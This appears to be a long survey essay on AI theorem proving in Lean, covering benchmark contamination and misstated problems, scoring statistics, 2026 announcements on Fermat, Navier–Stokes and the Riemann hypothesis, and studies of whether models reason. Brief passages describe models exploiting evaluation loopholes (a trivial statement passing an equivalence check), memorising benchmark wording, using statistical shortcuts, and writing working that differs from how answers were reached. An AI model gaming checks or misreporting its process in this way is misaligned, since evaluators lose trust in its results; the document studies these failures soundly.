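Researchers can look for memorisation by changing the problems slightly. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected the wording of miniF2F problems and had models translate them into Lean. On the test problems, with a single attempt at each, a specialised translator's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.5%, while the accuracy of the general-purpose model o4-mini rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the specialised models had seen the original wording in training, which would explain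 the pattern, but the corrections may also have made some problems harder to translate.

If a model copies a formal proof from its training data and Lean accepts it, the theorem is still proved. But the benchmark score is then weaker evidence that the model could prove a theorem that has no published proof.

### How people choose the problems

Putnam contestants have three hours for six problems, so each problem needs a solution that a very good student can find and write down in about an hour. The examiners also know that a solution exists. A prover tested on these problems gets no credit for noticing that a claim is false or for dropping a hopeless approach to an important question.

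Benchmarks drawn from research results are also selective, mainly because Mathlib lacks many definitions. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers from the *Annals* on how hard it would be to state the main theorem in Lean. They formalised 36 of the 40 theorems in the easiest grade and none of the 74 in the two hardest. The set covers 8 of 13 papers in combinatorics but 2 of 29 on partial differential equations. Proving 40 of 50 statements therefore doesn't show that provers can handle 80% of what the journal publishes.

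A statement that is easy to write can still be very hard to prove. Some theorems in the set about finite groups have elementary statements, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups.

### Starting from a formal statement

A prover that receives a formal statement doesn't have to work out what the problem means, and it may not have to find the answer either. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as a number or formula, as well as a proof that it is right. Older benchmarks wrote the answer into the theorem, which can remove the hardest part of the problem. *PutnamBench* keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so evaluators can supply or withhold it.

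Ospanov and colleagues tested how well systems prove problems that are stated in natural language. They used a corrected version of miniF2F in which solvers must also find the answers. A small version of Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 72.5% of the test problems when given the formal statements. When another model first had to translate the problems into formal statements, the two models together solved 61.5%. Human experts judged the translations and gave no credit for a proof if the translation had drastically simplified the problem.

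Language models accepted far more of these translations than the experts did. For one translator, a model accepted 97.5% of the translations of the original test problems, while the experts accepted 62.7%. These systems are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but a gap this large is a good reason for people to check a sample.

### Misstated problems

Many mistakes in formal statements come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean has to return a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. Consider these two statements:

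```lean
theorem add_back (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by
  sorry

theorem square_gap (a b : ℕ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b ≥ 0 := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

The equation (a − b) + b = a is true for integers but false for natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero. If a is 2 and b is 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, not 2. No prover can solve this item, but a benchmark would count that as the prover's failure.

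The second statement looks like a standard competition inequality, normally proved by writing the left side as (a − b)². Here the proof uses no algebra, because the left side is a natural number and every natural number is at least 0. The same proof would also show that a − b ≥ 0 for all a and b, which is false for integers. Declaring a and b as integers fixes both statements.

Similar errors can occur in Lean, where division by zero and the real square root of a negative number both return 0. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) used automatic checkers to search for such errors in about 10,000 problems from miniF2F, ProofNet, three other benchmarks and their variants. The checkers reported 4,833 possible faults. In 398 cases they also produced conclusive evidence, such as a counterexample or a proof that no values satisfy the hypotheses. The 4,833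 reports include false alarms and often count the same problem in several variants, so the total isn't a count of wrong problems.

In one problem from the ProverBench benchmark, the Lean statement is that x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ whenever x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. This is false, because x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 satisfy the hypothesis but turn the conclusion into 0 = 1. The source had swapped x and u, and the translation into Lean left out the condition u = y − 2x.

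Another example seems less serious than Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest. In a ProofNet exercise, T is a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V, and the task is to show that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in 0 and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they say the theorem requires. But by the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, every subspace of V has a complement, and any complement of the null space will do for U, so the Lean statement is true even though it is unfaithful to the textbook.

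Ospanov and colleagues checked all of miniF2F by hand and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen were unprovable, 13 of them in the test half. Many more were too easy. They then gave five provers 32 attempts per problem on the original test half and on two corrected versions:

| Prover | Original | Corrected | Corrected, with answers to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
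| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, small version | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

All five provers scored lower after the errors were corrected, but their ranking stayed the same. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B gained 5 of the 13 repaired problems and lost 17 of the 85 that had been too easy, which accounts for 12 of its net loss of 13. For Goedel-Prover-V2, the same two groups account for only 2 of the 19 problems lost, so other corrections or luck must have played a part.

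If 13 of miniF2F's 244 test statements are unprovable, nobody can score above 94.7% on that version. Seed-Prover's 99.6% must come from a version with most of those statements repaired. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used variants and note that papers often don't identify the one used.

More recent benchmarks have fewer errors but still contain some. The maintainers of PutnamBench accepted corrections to 28 problems that Aleph Prover had identified as misstated. An audit of the frozen set from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful statements out of 100. Four were unprovable, seven were at least as hard as intended, and three were weaker than intended. The faults therefore lower scores on this set slightly more than they raise them.

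Experts miss errors even when they check each other's work. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing and reviewing their 50 statements, then ran several audits with language models. The audits found mistakes in 11 statements, which the team fixed before release. They also found missing assumptions in the published theorems of seven papers. For example, one bound contains the logarithm of a quantity ℓ and fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0.

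Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a proof. The tactic `native_decide` proves a goal by running compiled code, so accepting it means trusting Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. *Formal Conjectures* forbids it. Vals AI once rejected it but now accepts it, because the instructions to models had forbidden only new axioms. This changed the scores of seven models by one problem each.

### Sampling error

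Suppose a prover solves 95% of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F. If we treat these as a random sample from a larger collection of similar problems, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 244) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. For a score of 68% on 100 problems, it is about 9 points. The difference between Claude Opus 5 with Lean (68%) and the early version of AlphaProof Nexus (66%) on the frozen set therefore tells us almost nothing about which would do better on other problems. With 14 out of 20, as in some of the Live Lean Triathlon results, the margin is about 20 points.

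The formula fails for perfect scores, where it gives a margin of zero. A prover with a true success rate of 97% would still solve 100 problems out of 100 about 5% of the time.

When two provers attempt the same problems, we can learn more by looking only at those that one solved and the other missed. On 244 problems, scores of 95% and 97% differ by five problems. If the higher-scoring prover solved everything the other did plus those five, the result suggests that it is better but isn't conclusive. When two equally good provers differ on five problems, the same prover solves all five about one time in sixteen. The evidence is weaker if each prover solved some problems that the other missed.

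In *Formal Conjectures*, scores from ten runs of the same prover on the frozen set had standard deviations between 0.9 and 2.1 points. These reflect chance in the prover's output but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Since the problems were not picked at random from the mathematics people care about, the uncertainty about how well a prover would do on other mathematics is larger than any of these figures.

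### When every problem is solved

Once several systems have solved every problem in a benchmark, it can no longer rank them by accuracy, but it can still compare their cost and speed. Among the four systems with perfect scores on ProofBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.56 and took just under six minutes per problem, while Aleph Prover cost $9.35 and took 18 minutes.

A benchmark can saturate quickly. In December 2025, Logical Intelligence solved 637 of PutnamBench's 672 problems; the previous best was 462 of 660. By 6 January 2026, it had solved 668. The last four took until August. Once a benchmark is nearly saturated, further gains depend on a few problems, which may be unusual or misstated.

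Adding new problems delays saturation and reduces contamination. Cao and colleagues plan to add 20 theorems every six months. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* accepts new problems from anyone, subject to review, and now includes AnnalsChallenge. The organisers usually leave out problems that Aristotle can solve in a single query, which they admit puts Aristotle at a disadvantage. The top score on lean-eval rose from 45 solved problems in June 2026 to 264 by late November, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already proved. The problem set also grew over those months, so the two counts can't be compared as shares of the total.

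Open problems offer better protection against contamination because there is no complete proof to memorise. *Formal Conjectures* includes a frozen set of 100 statements that were listed as open, and every system initially scored zero on them. Seventeen are now classed as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three had already been settled in the literature. Failures on the other 83 are hard to interpret because nobody knows which of them can feasibly be proved.

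A prover may also fail because it stops early. *AutoformBench* (2026) sets a budget for each problem, and an agent that reports failure before using 10% of it is told to keep working.

Live Lean Triathlon gives the agent a formal statement alone, with a formal sketch of the lemmas, or with an informal proof. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 8 of the 20 problems from the statement alone and 14 with either kind of help, though it reached 14 much faster with the sketch. Cao and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign of the limits of unguided search. But their results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are evidence against this, since it worked for much longer and, without help, solved more problems than Claude did with a sketch.

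Writing formal statements is harder to test well. One option is to require a Lean proof that the model's statement is equivalent to a reference version. But any two theorems that Lean can prove are equivalent in this sense, so once a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is available, a model could offer 2 + 2 = 4 as its translation of the theorem and prove the equivalence. Cao and colleagues propose limiting the length of the equivalence proof, which would rule out this trick for theorems that are hard to prove, but not for those with short proofs.

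## What have learned systems proved outside the benchmarks?

Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so Claude could work from published arguments and mainly had to supply the steps they leave out. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude had to find an argument as well as formalise it.

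### Formal proofs of known theorems

Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At 13 million lines, it is about six times the size of Mathlib. One researcher directed dozens of agents, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, who compiled the code on a borrowed machine, praised the result but is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof. He and six other mathematicians who work with Lean explain why in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They argue that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable mainly if people can use the code to do more mathematics. They expect Claude's code to have little lasting value.

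In February 2026, a team was already formalising Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. That month, the company Math, Inc. produced AI-generated Lean proofs of her sphere-packing results. The team found that cleaning up this code was more trouble than starting again, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with plenty of help from AI.

The classification of finite simple groups was a better candidate for checking, because the published proof takes about 15,000 pages and most mathematicians who rely on it have not read all of it. Axiom Math (2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, formalised the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Lean accepted the finished proof, so the agents must have corrected or avoided every serious error.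 The main remaining risk is a mistake in the thousands of lines that define the groups on the classification's list.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem concerns these equations for a fluid of constant density in three dimensions:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

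Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its internal friction) and f an external force. The Euler equations are the same with ν = 0. A flow "blows up" if it starts smooth but its speed, or the rate at which the speed changes from place to place, becomes infinite in finite time.

The official version of the problem can be solved in more than one way. A solver can prove that smooth solutions always exist when no external force acts on the fluid (f = 0), or give a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. OpenAI proved that a blow-up can happen with an external force, but not that it can happen without one.

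Allowing a force f makes the problem easier but not trivial. We could take any flow that blows up and define f as whatever makes the equation hold, but f would usually blow up too. The difficulty is finding a flow for which f stays smooth up to and including the moment of blow-up.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to construct such flows, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to extend it. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs of blow-up with a smooth force for three sets of equations, including Euler's. The other two, which Tao (2026) discusses in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, describe flow through porous material and flow driven by differences in temperature or density. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) explained the method, which repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The slower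 parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially, so that it dominates by the time the next one is added. Earlier versions of the method had needed a force that was not completely smooth.

Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking the AI's contributions into an acceptable written form, then released the work earlier than planned. They held back a fourth result, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, because its Lean verification had not finished. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) remarks that both sides were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

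The Lean proof leaves Avigad and colleagues with little doubt that OpenAI's theorem is correct. They describe the written proof as mostly incomprehensible, and it differs from the Lean version in places. Many mathematicians were angry about how OpenAI obtained the result and about the credit for its ideas. This dispute matters because, if the model followed an approach that people had already found, the proof is weaker evidence that the model could have found one by itself.

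On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without a force. This is stronger than proving blow-up with a smooth force, since f = 0 is itself a smooth force. Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof starts from a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales. It then shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximation. Similarly, we can prove that 2 has a square root near 1.414 by checking that 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more.

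| Blow-up result | Date (2026) | External force | People named | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous medium, Boussinesq and Euler | September | smooth | Alpöge, Buckmaster | reworked by its authors |
| Navier–Stokes | September | yes | none (OpenAI) | mostly incomprehensible, according to Avigad and colleagues |
| Euler | November | none | Alpöge, Buckmaster, Coiculescu | readable |
| Navier–Stokes | November | none | Alpöge, Buckmaster | strategy clear, but needs rewriting |

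All the results in the table have Lean proofs.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model. They cover 372 problems, or about two papers per problem, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *Quanta Magazine* counted 377 results, as Torres notes, perhaps because a few problems have more than one result.

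People contributed much less to these papers than to Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each of the 372 groups of papers corresponds to one of these problems, OpenAI released papers on about 9% of them. This rate is more informative than a list of successes, but it doesn't measure the model's general mathematical ability, because people chose the problems.

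The amount of Lean code grew after the release. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 papers checked in Lean on 8 October, or 22%. OpenAI had promised to add more, and by mid-November Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026) believes this is true of the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a proposed link between the shapes of spaces and higher-dimensional algebra. The code for the other 250 or so does state the main theorem, but when Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet run the full set of checks on many of them.

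A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mistakes in papers that cite each other are therefore not independent, so counting the papers overstates the number of separate arguments behind them. One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

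Mathematicians disagreed about whether OpenAI should have worked this way. In September an advisory group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and to fund work on understanding the results. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice about how to release the papers, and would fund workshops and conferences. Avigad and colleagues found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the collection, but thought most of the written accounts were impenetrable.

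### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic. In August 2026, before the Riemann proof, the company published a result by Claude on the zeros of the zeta function, a by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another of its mathematicians, examined the result and that a Lean version passed Comparator.

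Kakaes, in *Quanta Magazine*, describes the work on the Riemann proof as months of repeated, expert-guided effort, in contrast to OpenAI's single prompts. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's published timeline is shorter, from 6 October to 16 November. The two accounts are compatible if the months include his earlier work with Claude. Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the primes. From then on, he says, Claude went well beyond what he could have done.

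The argument comes from Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of an equation over a finite number system. To bound the number of solutions N, Stepanov constructs a nonzero polynomial that vanishes to a high order m at every solution, as (x − 3)ᵐ does at x = 3. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting a zero of order m as m zeros. Therefore mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

This doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary primes, because mathematicians test the order of a zero by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating a high-order zero with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. A sum over primes up to X takes about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million.

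*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three steps:

1. The chains of theta lifts give an upper bound for certain sums over primes, after subtracting the part that everyone expects. For any small ε, these sums are at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as we like.
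2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part β above ½, the sums would swing up and down by roughly x^β. Suppose β is 0.6. Taking ε = 0.01 gives an upper bound of x^0.59, and the upward swings would eventually break it. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros that the hypothesis is about come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part below ½ would have a partner with real part above ½, which the previous step excludes. All these zeros therefore have real part exactly ½.

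Almost all the difficulty lies in proving the upper bound. People working on the guide used two kernels to check separately that the bound, taken as an assumption, implies the Riemann hypothesis. The accounts for human readers have also covered those deductions best. Rubinstein derives the hypothesis from a similar inequality, which he reduces to his thirteen unproved assumptions. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a short derivation that uses sums over primes sampled at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It too leaves the essential bound unproved. Readers who want the whole proof still need the Lean code.

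Alpöge released about 17 million lines of that code, with no comments and no accompanying paper. He had drafted a version in ordinary language with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. The code comes to fewer than 70 lines for each page of the draft, so its length comes mainly from the argument itself rather than from Lean's need for detail. The mathematician Thomas Bloom said this length surprised him more than the claim did.

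Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof quickly, and five days later Sernau and colleagues posted a simpler version. Its readable edition has about 300,000 lines, and its compact edition is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original.

People outside Anthropic checked the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the classical hypothesis the day after the announcement. If the public had to rely on the company's word, the timing would be a good reason for caution, because the announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

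It is harder to say how much of the achievement is Alpöge's. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog (Persiflage, 2026), suggests that both his skill in steering AI and his access to better models and more computation must have mattered, but leaves open how much each contributed. Nobody has reported what the same model would have done with a one-line prompt, or what another number theorist would have achieved with it. Alpöge had also been preparing for the problem since his student days. The proof shows what one expert and one model could do together, but it doesn't show that the model could have done it alone.

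### Verified but not yet understood

Alpöge has said that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. On the day of the announcement, Tao ranked the Riemann hypothesis last of three results, all with Lean proofs, by how far people had "digested" them. He put the Euler blow-up first because it has a readable proof. The Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force came second because its strategy is clear but its paper still needs professional rewriting. The Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof existed only as Lean code at that point. All three are equally proved, and the ranking reflects only how much work remains before people can explain and use the ideas.

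In a post on 3 September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. A proof either way would hardly change the work of engineers and weather forecasters, who already know from experience what their simulations can do. On this view, much of the problem's value lay in the mathematics that people would develop while trying to solve it, and they have less reason to try once the answer is known.

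Buzzard discusses the same worry in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), although he is excited about the future of the subject. One of his examples, from the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who refuses to use AI, is the record for the rank of an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a type of equation in two variables, and its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun's curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations, and Scholze thinks people learned nothing from them.

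Buzzard disagrees with some critics' claim that mathematicians began to praise understanding only when machines started to prove theorems, and he has a good case. William Thurston had already argued in 1994 that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, and mathematicians have long valued prize-winning proofs for their ideas as well as their conclusions.

Nesterov (2026), a doctoral student, compares proofs with software in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as what we now call a formal proof. Mathematicians adopted the definition but wrote for human readers, and to Nesterov's knowledge nobody ever submitted an article in Hilbert's format. Programmers, by contrast, now regard a program as something that runs on a computer, whether or not anybody understands it. For example, a neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess even though no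 one can find the chess insight in its numbers.

The comparison is useful, but opaque proofs are in a better position than opaque programs because a correct formal proof covers every case of the theorem, while a chess network can still lose its next game. But a mathematician who reads a proof often wants an idea that will help with a different problem, whereas someone who uses a chess program usually just wants a good move. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI might "solve" mathematics as many people say it has solved chess and Go. A game ends when somebody wins, but mathematicians can keep using a proof after the theorem is settled.

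Benjamin Friedman is more sceptical about what a Lean certificate gives a reader. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He thinks he has to study a theorem and convince himself of it to know that it is true. He takes an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point will soon see why there can't be one. A formal proof might instead substitute the line's equation into the circle's and use the fact that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. Checking this proof by machine would confirm the claim without helping anyone picture why it is true.

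Lean is an unusual authority because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, as dozens of people did for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians also rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Still, Friedman is right that running a kernel doesn't show a person why a theorem is true. His objection concerns what an individual mathematician knows, and gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

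An unread proof can already be useful, at least for deducing other theorems. Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n. The inequality is

σ(n) < e^γ × n × ln ln n for every n above 5,040,

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Soon after the release, volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean version of Robin's argument and obtained a complete formal proof of the inequality. Nobody had to understand the 17 million lines to do this.

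### Formalising everything

If AI can formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, it may soon be able to formalise most published mathematics. Avigad and colleagues would welcome this if people did it well, but they consider a bad formalisation of known results worse than none. They want a library with good definitions, which mathematicians and AI systems can use to explore generalisations and check new arguments as they write them. They fear that formalising everything as fast as possible, as some have urged, would spend millions of dollars on code that nobody uses, discourage better research, and perhaps set the field back by decades.

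Bad code can do harm even though mathematicians can ignore it, as the sphere-packing team did. Once a theorem has a formal proof, a better one may attract less money and effort. Bad definitions can also spread to later work. Axiom's statement of the classification already imports an AI-generated library, and any errors in that library's definitions carry over to the theorems that rely on them.

Avigad and colleagues praise Anthropic's result on the zeros of the zeta function and OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Other mathematicians understood both results and built on them.

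## Does producing checked proofs show that a model reasons?

People who say an AI system "reasons" can mean at least three things: that the whole system outputs valid proofs, that its language model contributes more than blind search would, or that the model's own steps follow logical rules.

The accepted proofs of 2025 and 2026 show that whole systems can output valid proofs. But given enough time, a program that lists every derivation in order of length and checks each one can also do this, and few people would say that it reasons.

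The model clearly improves on blind search. Suppose a proof takes 20 tactics and there are 100 to choose from at each step. Random choices produce that proof once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. A model that gives the right tactic a probability of one half each time produces it about once in a million. In experiments that changed only the model, smaller Gemini models failed on every Erdős problem that a stronger one had proved. But beating blind search is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that had memorised the proofs would also do it, and so does the theorem prover Vampire, whose search rules people wrote by hand.

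Every step in an accepted proof follows logical rules, because the kernel rejects any that doesn't. It is much harder to tell how the model picks those steps. Its choices might depend on which statements follow from which, or on wording and other cues that usually accompany a correct step. On familiar problems, either basis for choosing can lead to the same proof.

### The argument that models only imitate

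The best-known sceptical argument comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues questioned the race to build ever larger language models. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. Bender repeats this description in a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, where she applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" to language models that generate text and denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot".

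Bender (2024) defines meaning as a relationship between linguistic form (marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth) and something outside language, and the argument depends on this definition. Text contains only form, so on this view a model trained only on text has nothing from which to learn meaning.

Even if this is right, it doesn't settle whether a model can follow logical rules. Lean's kernel has no access to meaning in this sense either. It compares expressions by fixed rules, and it would treat `op` the same way whatever the symbol stood for. The claim that matters for proofs is that models combine forms according to how they combine in the training data. That fits a model trained only to predict text. It fits less well once developers also train the model on whether a kernel accepts its proofs, because this training raises the probability of some strings because they are valid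 proofs, however rare they are in human writing.

### Shortcuts in a simple logic task

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested rule-following directly. Each problem lists some facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion follows. For example, given that Alice is smart and cautious, that anyone smart and cautious is kind, and that anyone kind is happy, it follows that Alice is happy. This example takes two steps, and the problems took up to six. The meanings of the adjectives don't help, because a program assigns them at random.

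The researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to answer "true" or "false". They generated 560,000 examples with each of two methods. In the rules-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out what followed. In the answers-first method, they chose which adjectives were true of Alice and then picked rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce any problem of the permitted size.

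After training on rules-first problems, BERT correctly answered 95.5% of new rules-first problems that needed six steps, but only 57.3% of six-step answers-first problems. After training on answers-first problems, it correctly answered 99.9% of those that needed two steps, but only 53.0% of two-step rules-first problems. Training on a mixture raised accuracy above 95% on both types. The researchers then slightly changed how the answers-first problems were generated, so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

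BERT was large enough to do better, but training didn't produce the right weights. When Zhang, Li and colleagues set the weights by hand so that nearly every layer carries out one round of deduction, the model solved every problem of up to ten steps.

The model learned statistical shortcuts instead. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable and never makes one unprovable, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". A model can use this correlation to guess the answer without deriving anything. The researchers could remove this cue from the data, but there are countless others, and removing them all at once isn't feasible.

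This result weakens the best evidence that a network had learned something general about implications between laws. Topaz's transformer did well on unseen laws, but those laws came from the same list as its training laws. BERT also did well on unseen problems as long as they were generated by the same method as its training problems.

### Errors that grow with the number of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied three tasks whose number of steps is easy to vary: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent ones. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

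Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications didn't fix this. The model became nearly perfect on problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed the working. The test problems it got right were also more likely to contain partial calculations from the training data. In one set of four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. The model had evidently reached many of these answers by a method other than the one it wrote down.

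Dziri and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step, and let c be the largest probability that a wrong intermediate result leads back to a right one by luck. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

For long calculations, the bound approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the model ends up right at most 9% of the time, although it gets 99% of individual steps right. But such a small c assumes that the model recovers only by luck. A model that rereads its work, or repairs a faulty line after Lean reports an error, can recover much more often. If c were 0.09, the bound would be 90%.

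These results describe BERT, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and are now out of date. A model could not produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with millions of lines if its accuracy always collapsed after a few dozen steps. But the kernel caught the errors along the way, so the proof doesn't show how reliable the model's individual steps were.

### Renamed and reworded problems

A prover that follows logical rules should still work when the names in a problem change. Li (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* using the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that builds arithmetic from a few axioms. Li replaced names like `add` with increasingly random strings in all 68 problems, and allowed only the axioms, earlier theorems and basic tactics.

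Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o proved significantly fewer theorems as the names became less readable. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant drop, though all five models took longer. With only 68 problems, a small drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The models might also have recognised arithmetic under the new names, but Li found no sign of this in their answers.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found a similar split among models that had to work out the successive positions in 35 games from written rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with random names in the rules as with the original ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b did worse. Unrelated dictionary words hurt the performance of those two models more than random strings did, which suggests that they were using the meanings of the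 names.

Rewording can matter even when the names stay readable. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote the miniF2F problems in about 5,700 ways and used Lean to certify that each version was equivalent to the original. All three provers tested did worse on a randomly chosen rewording. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's performance fell much more on the development half of the benchmark than on the test half, which the researchers take as a sign that its developers had tuned it to the original wording. But for some theorems, the model failed all 64 attempts at the original and succeeded in all 16 attempts at a reworded version. Memorising the originals can't explain those results, which show that the model's success depends on details that make no logical difference.

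Another test is to combine two easy problems. Anyone who can show that x² + 1 ≥ 2x should also be able to show that (x² + 1)(y² + 1) ≥ 4xy for positive x and y, which is two copies of the same inequality multiplied together. In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) made variants like this from 75 inequalities. Most provers did far worse on the variants, even when the prompt included a formal proof of the original. OpenAI's o3 solved such problems easily in ordinary language, so the difficulty probably lay partly in writing Lean. Many of the provers relied heavily on one automatic tactic for inequalities, which works poorly on longer expressions.

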